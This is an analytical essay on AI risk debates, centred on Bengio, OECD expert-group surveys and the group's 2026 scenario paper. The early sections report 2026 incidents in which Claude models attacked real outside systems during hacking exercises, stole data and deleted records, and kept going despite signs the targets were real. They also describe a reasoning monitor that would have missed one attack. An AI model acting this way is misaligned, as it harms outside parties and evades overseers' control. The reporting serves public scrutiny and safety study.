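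Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report. Before the launch of the 2026 edition, he said that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", as Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reported. The examples included early signs of deception and cheating. Anthropic later called in METR after break-ins by its Claude models. The company had given the models hacking exercises in which they had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine. It told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and in four cases they attacked real outside systems.

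| Model | What it did | What follow-up work found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, and used credentials leaked from one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security company's database | In re-runs, it stopped only when given unambiguous proof that the internet was real |
| Internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real | In most re-runs, it kept attacking |
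| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | It attacked much less often when there were clues that it had no authorisation |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had made only a preliminary assessment by September |

In July, Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation and found that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and were willing to do harm to finish a task. When Mythos 5 came across signs that the internet was real, it sometimes noted that its next step would work either way.

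There are good reasons not to treat this as an escape. The models were told to hack something as part of the exercises, and Anthropic had removed the safeguards it puts on released products. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. It was judging its own products, but it revised its account in a way that made them look worse.

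The misconfiguration is a weaker excuse than it first appears, because Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet in a separate test where the UK's AI Security Institute had given it access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). There were also other incidents that year besides the four cases. Bengio told the Security Council about agents that launched coordinated attacks and tried to evade detection. This doesn't match what Anthropic found, so he probably meant incidents at other companies, such as the one Benton describes, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

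A system that pursues its task past a limit its makers took for granted is doing what Russell predicted, though nothing here amounts to machines that people can no longer stop. The most worrying detail is that one of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it concluded from that reasoning that nothing was real.

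People who think state capacity should come first can cite the same evidence. Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of behaviour this serious. Its first search, of about 141,000 records, missed a set that contained the fourth case, and it then searched roughly 481 million. A government that could not run or check such a search would have to trust the company's account of the result, whatever its laws required. A government without expert staff to decide who gets one of Bengio's licences would have the same problem.

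Tests can measure whether control gets harder as models improve. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. If the rate keeps falling in more capable models, when outsiders run the tests and the models can't tell they are being tested, the fear of imminent loss of control will look exaggerated. Bengio's position will be very hard to dispute if models start to hide what they have done, or carry on after unambiguous proof that they are harming real people.

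### Does the fear of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

People can argue for putting present harms first without proving that extinction is impossible, because researchers, money and legislators' time are limited, and those who lose a job or a benefit to a faulty system need help now. Talk of all-powerful machines may also serve the companies by making their products sound impressive and drawing attention away from how they behave today. Bengio told the Security Council that many people take the companies' warnings for a marketing stunt. He understood the distrust, but answered that many independent experts had confirmed the dangerous behaviour.

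In an interview with Garrison Lovely from about 2024, Bengio called the choice between addressing AI's immediate harms and its existential risk a false one, and argued that society can work on both. Lovely pointed out that Bengio had spent years on the immediate harms himself, but conceded that many people who work on existential risk pay those harms little attention. Bengio's career shows that one person can care about both, but funders and parliaments may not.

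The 2026 incidents support him up to a point. When Opus 4.7 deleted a real company's records, it caused immediate harm through the kind of failure studied by people who worry about loss of control. Incident reporting and liability would help in such cases, whichever danger a government had in mind. They would do much less for someone whom a hiring program rejects unfairly, because the program may be working exactly as its owner intended, and a monitor that looks for rogue agents would not detect the problem.

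Bengio and Karnofsky fear the same catastrophe but differ on corporate power. Bengio lists the concentration of that power among his three global threats, and if people followed his advice to leave the leading companies, those companies would lose talent. Karnofsky's plan relies on at least one careful company staying in the lead, which means accepting that it will be rich and powerful. Someone who cares mainly about corporate power would side with Bengio over Karnofsky on this point.

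Budgets would be better evidence than either side's assurances. The critics would be right about distraction if regulators and funders cut their work on discrimination, surveillance or labour as they took on advanced AI, but not if they funded the new work with additional money. The $200 million for LawZero is a case worth checking, since the size of the grant doesn't show what Canada and Germany would otherwise have spent it on.

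## How the membership shaped the group's published work

Readers can often trace an argument in an OECD publication to one of the group's meetings, but they can rarely tell who made it. The OECD labels five of its meeting summaries "non-attributional". The only summary that includes names covers the third meeting, in November 2023, when members worked through scenarios together. The OECD lists no summary of the fourth meeting.

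### What members disagreed about

At the first meeting, in July 2023, members split over open-source models, according to the OECD. Some saw them as a way to stop companies from keeping the most important AI proprietary. Others feared misuse and accidents if powerful models had too few controls. By November 2024, the recorded view was that the risks and benefits of openness depend on the case. Both sides could accept that view, but it doesn't settle how a government should treat any particular model.

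In September 2023 members debated comparing AI to nuclear weapons, whose treaties people often propose as a model for AI. One expert objected that the comparison soon fails because AI is embedded in society and its harm is invisible. Others replied that radiation is invisible too. The dispute led to further work, and by June 2024 the group was analysing which parts of the usual analogies, including nuclear energy and biological weapons, fit AI. The OECD also had a draft paper on these analogies.

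At the same September meeting, one expert wanted debates about AI's broad effects on society to take priority over narrower questions of AI safety, partly because countries in the Global South have very different needs. Another agreed that governance was the final goal, but considered safety work an essential step towards making governments able to regulate. There may have been very few people on each side of these disputes, since the OECD attributes most of the positions to "one expert".

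The disagreement over AGI was wider and came up throughout the June 2024 meeting. According to the OECD, several members wanted a separate line of work on AGI, including the risk that people lose control of it, and asked what governments would do if AGI arrived by 2027. Several others thought AI circles already paid too much attention to both doomsday and utopian versions of AGI. One sceptic argued that big technology companies often drive the discussion to secure funding, and that narrower systems could pose tremendous challenges without reaching AGI. Another wanted to start with the risks best supported by evidence.

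In July 2023 members agreed that discussions and publications should respect diverging views instead of forcing a moderate consensus. Two months later they suggested the Oxford Process, in which scholars debate a controversy until they agree on a fair description of what divides them. The OECD replied that members would see drafts of future publications and could check that the debates were fairly described. In November 2024 members were still asking for a clear way to handle disagreement and for publications that reflect it. One suggested printing the distribution of answers. The suggestion came too late for the group's main report, which the OECD published the same day.

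### Two accounts of one week

Emerj, the market research firm of group member Daniel Faggella, published its own account of the November 2024 meeting. *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge* (2024) reports that some participants worried about losing control of advanced AI, but "the majority were hesitant to prioritize this as a near-term focus". The OECD's official summary does not mention AGI, and it mentions disagreement over risk only in describing the draft safety report that Bengio presented.

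Emerj's account gives no count, and GPAI delegates also attended, so the majority it describes may not have been a majority of the group's members. It also calls the meeting a rare candid discussion of AGI within the OECD, although members had debated the subject at length five months earlier. The account is still useful because Faggella was there, and a reluctant majority would fit the views the OECD had recorded in June.

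According to both accounts, participants strongly supported scenario planning. Scenarios suited a divided group because members could include human-level AI as one possible future without declaring it a priority.

### How the survey turned opinions into scores

In August 2023, the OECD sent members a survey to measure their views. The survey had 131 items: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions. The items came from the OECD's research, earlier events and the members, who brainstormed and checked the draft list. Members scored each item from 0 to 10 for importance and for actionability.

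Importance meant how much governments should focus on the item, considering both the size of its effects and their probability. A 6 meant that the issue was important but not among the most important, an 8 that it was among the most important, and a 10 that it was the most important of all. Members who agreed that human extinction would be the worst possible outcome could therefore score it very differently if they disagreed about its likelihood. Actionability meant how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve over the next 10 to 20 years if the political will existed.

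The OECD then sorted the items into four groups, and later gave three of them milder names:

| Importance | Actionability | Original name | Later name |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low-hanging fruit | Policy opportunities |
| High | Low | Dedicated attention needed | Heightened attention needed |
| Low | High | Nice to haves | (unchanged) |
| Low | Low | Not worth it | Not high priority |

It also measured disagreement by calculating the variance of each item's scores, which is their average squared distance from the mean. Suppose ten members score two risks for importance. For risk A, five members give 5 and five give 7. For risk B, six give 10 and four give 0. Both risks have a mean of 6, but the variance is 1 for risk A and 24 for risk B. The mean is close to every member's score for risk A but far from every score for risk B, because most members think risk B is of the highest importance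 and the rest think it doesn't matter at all.

Changes in membership affect risk B's mean far more than risk A's. If two members who gave risk B a 10 are replaced by two who give it 0, its mean falls from 6 to 4. If two members who gave risk A a 7 are replaced by two who give it 5, its mean falls only from 6 to 5.6. In a group of 50, replacing five members could change a fully polarised item's mean by one point. Ranking by mean score also puts polarised items at a disadvantage. If every score is either 0 or 10, 80% of members must give an item a 10 for it to average 8.

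Some members suspected a bias of this kind in the early results. They said people tend to favour what they already know, which may have been why AI safety items scored strongly and risks came out somewhat more important than benefits. Their comment is the most direct sign in the summaries that the choice of members affected the results, since the organisers had recruited a good number of people who work on AI risk for a living. But it was the opinion of a few members about provisional figures, and the OECD left the scores out of its summary because submissions were still arriving.

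Staff also decided how to use members' ratings. To build scenarios for the November 2023 meeting, Hobbs took the top fifth of items by importance, about 26, and kept those in the top half for actionability. The resulting bad futures included poor governance of high-risk models, misuse, harmful concentrations of power and an international race that undermines safety. This filter would have removed any catastrophe that members considered very important but nearly impossible for governments to prevent. Members had warned the OECD about confusing low actionability with low priority, and asked it to make the difference clear.

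### From the survey to three lists of ten

By June 2024 the list was down to 125 items, with five fewer risks and one fewer policy option. The OECD had planned two reports on the survey, one of them on policy solutions. The November 2024 report covers benefits, risks and policies together, with ten priorities for each.

Making the three lists equal in length was an editorial choice. Each has ten items, which is nearly half of the 21 benefits, about a quarter of the 38 risks and less than a sixth of the 66 policies. A benefit could therefore be included with a much lower percentile rank in its category than a policy could. The format also gave benefits and risks equal space, although members had rated risks somewhat higher in the early results.

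The paper's abstract lists faster scientific progress, productivity gains and better forecasting among the benefits of AI. The policies it lists include clearer liability rules, AI "red lines", investment in safety and adequate risk management. There is only weak evidence that the red lines reflect the influence of Russell, the co-chair, although they are one of his main demands. His red lines are mostly about what an AI system itself must never do, while the proposal for a red lines project that the group discussed in November 2024 was about high-risk industries. One expert connected that proposal with the European Union's AI Act, which has its own prohibitions.

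Members could influence the report but did not have the final say. The OECD had told them at the start that the "overall message and substance" of its planned publications was open to their input. In June 2024, Rossi invited them to comment on the draft. The Secretariat was then to revise it and send it to AIGO's government delegates for review before publication.

### Did a wider membership change the message?

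The 2024 report can be roughly compared with the closed workshop of October 2022, which included eleven outside experts on advanced AI and long-term risk. According to the OECD, the workshop's participants agreed that AI could produce critical risks, potentially including existential ones, and that "these risks merit the attention of governments". The closest equivalent in the 2024 report is harm from AI systems with misaligned objectives, which DataGuidance's *International* (2024) lists as one of the ten priority risks. The OECD mentions neither misalignment nor extinction in the report's abstract.

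It looks as if a broader group diluted the message. But the five risks that the OECD does mention in the abstract all have close relatives in the workshop summary:

| Risk in the 2024 abstract | Closest concern at the 2022 workshop |
|---|---|
| Increasingly sophisticated cyberattacks | AI in weapons, particularly cyber weapons |
| Manipulation, disinformation and fraud | Mass persuasion and manipulation |
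| Concentration of power | A small number of companies gaining very large power |
| Incidents in critical systems | Unreliable AI in chemical or nuclear plants |
| Worse inequality and poverty | Job losses, possibly starting with well-paid workers such as programmers |

The long-term specialists were thus already worried about most of the risks that the wider group later prioritised. They also said there was very little understanding of how significant AI risks are. They agreed that the risks merit governments' attention, which is a weaker claim than calling any of them the most important. The OECD likewise asked governments to pay attention to misalignment by naming it as one of ten priorities out of 38 risks.

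The main difference is that the workshop participants agreed about existential risk and the expert group did not. At the group's first meeting, members disagreed over whether AGI was possible, whether it might bring existential risks and how much time to spend on such questions. One member hoped to narrow the disagreement, which they said was holding up effective policy. The group's wider membership is a plausible cause, because the organisers deliberately recruited people who disagreed. ChatGPT's release between the two events could be another, because it made a specialist subject a matter of public dispute.

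The most convincing alternative explanation for the change in emphasis is the workshop's purpose. The workshop was part of a project on existential risks, so its participants were discussing a question the OECD had already chosen, while the 2024 report was meant to cover benefits and policies as well. However, purpose and membership are hard to separate, because the OECD invited long-term specialists specifically to discuss long-term risk.

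Secretariat drafting explains less, because OECD staff wrote up both events, though it could still account for the choice of format and the examples in the abstract. Delegates may well have preferred more familiar risks, and their review does distinguish the two documents, but the meeting summaries don't record any changes they requested. Rossi had suggested keeping formal OECD publications for subjects where thinking was aligned and member countries fully agreed, and using blog posts or working papers for exploratory material. Under that approach, a disputed risk would tend to lose prominence even if no delegate objected to it.

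The OECD's remit excludes defence. When a member asked for more on national security in June 2024, the Secretariat answered that this limited what it could recommend. The limit may explain why weapons, the first example in the workshop summary, appear in the 2024 abstract only as cyberattacks, but it doesn't explain the treatment of misalignment, which is also a civilian problem.

The broader membership probably ended the agreement on existential risk but had little effect on which other dangers the OECD highlighted. A better test would be to recalculate the survey ranking without the seven workshop participants who later joined the group, then without the company employees, and see which risks drop out of the top ten.

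### From the March 2025 comments to the 2026 scenarios

The paper on AI trajectories that Hobbs and colleagues published in February 2026 is easier to trace, because the plan and the members' objections to it are both on record. The four capability levels that Schönstein presented in March 2025 became four scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues illustrated each with the length of software task that AI could complete more than half the time by mid-2030, measured by how long the task takes a human expert:

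| Level proposed in 2025 | Scenario in 2026 | Assumption about task length | Software task by mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress Stalls | Levels off at twice the current length | 4 hours |
| Incremental advance | Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before | 2 days |
| Substantial advance | Progress Continues | Doubles at the current rate | 24 days |
| Transformative advance | Progress Accelerates | Each doubling is 10% faster than the one before | More than a month |

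The paper kept the four levels from the organisers' plan, but this is little evidence of ordinary members' influence, since they broadly accepted the plan. The change of date from 2035 to 2030 is better evidence, because members had said that policymakers needed to know what could happen by 2030. Members got only part of what they asked for, since the OECD had recorded agreement that several dates would be useful, such as 2027, 2030 and 2035. The drafters also had their own reasons to prefer 2030. They relied on estimates that developers could keep scaling up computing power at the current pace until about then, when electricity supply might start to limit them.

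Members had also argued about scope. Some wanted to include politics, economics and the spread of AI, while others thought the scenarios would be rigorous only if they covered few variables. The members compromised by starting with the technical capabilities of the most advanced systems and leaving the wider context for later. Hobbs and colleagues largely followed this approach, treating regulation, investment and public opinion as influences on the speed of progress rather than building separate scenarios around them.

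Another suggestion seems to have lasted longer. In June 2024, one member proposed "mediocre futures", in which a few abilities improve dramatically while old weaknesses remain. In March 2025, others pointed out that AI systems at the same general level could have very different mixes of abilities. The 2026 paper has eight variants of its main scenarios, most of which follow this idea. In "Forgetful AI", for example, systems reason and create well but can't durably learn anything new, and in "Digital-Only AI" they remain poor at physical tasks. The variants closely resemble the members' comments, though nobody can prove that they came from them.

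The drafters also handled AGI in a way that fits a divided group. They scored AI on nine abilities from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The Progress Accelerates scenario has a 5 for seven of them and a 4 for the two that involve robots and handling objects. Its AGI variant raises those two to 5, and its superintelligence variant goes beyond human level on the other seven. Hobbs and colleagues called both variants "speculative". By many definitions, though, the main scenario is already AGI, since its systems can do almost any professional task on a computer. Members who wanted the OECD to take AGI seriously therefore got most of the substance, although the term, which other members disliked, was confined to a variant.

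In March 2025 the group planned to assess how likely each scenario was, and the OECD had been preparing a separate forecasting exercise to compare its experts with superforecasters. Hobbs and colleagues ultimately gave no probabilities because they considered the uncertainty too great.

In Annex A they named the nine experts they had interviewed:

- Europe: Susan Leavy (Dublin), Nick Jennings (Loughborough), Fredrik Heintz (Linköping), Gopal Ramchurn (Southampton) and Jonas Sandbrink (the UK's AI Security Institute)
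- North America: Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell
- South America: Álvaro Soto (Pontifical Catholic University of Chile)
- Asia: Hiroshi Ishiguro (Osaka)

Of the nine people interviewed, only Russell and Bengio were on the expert group's July 2023 list. The drafters chose the nine for their knowledge of computer science or robotics, and listed none of them under a company or a rights organisation. The interviews therefore covered a narrower range of expertise than the group did, though they included someone from Latin America. The full group reviewed the proposed scenarios, which the drafters then refined. Nine government delegations, including those of Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, also contributed.

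Russell and Bengio could therefore influence the paper both as interviewees and through the group. The drafters also thanked the writing team of Bengio's International AI Safety Report. The paper in turn contributed to the 2026 edition of that report, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. Such exchange is normal among people working on the same question, but governments shouldn't treat the two documents as fully independent evidence.

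Hobbs and colleagues reported disagreement among the experts they consulted. The experts mostly expected something between Progress Slows and Progress Continues by 2030, but some thought superintelligence by then was plausible, and others doubted that AI would match people even in the coming decades. Hobbs and colleagues wrote "some experts" without giving numbers, so readers can't tell whether a view was held by one person or by half of those consulted. The distribution of answers that a member had suggested in November 2024 would have shown how many experts held each view.
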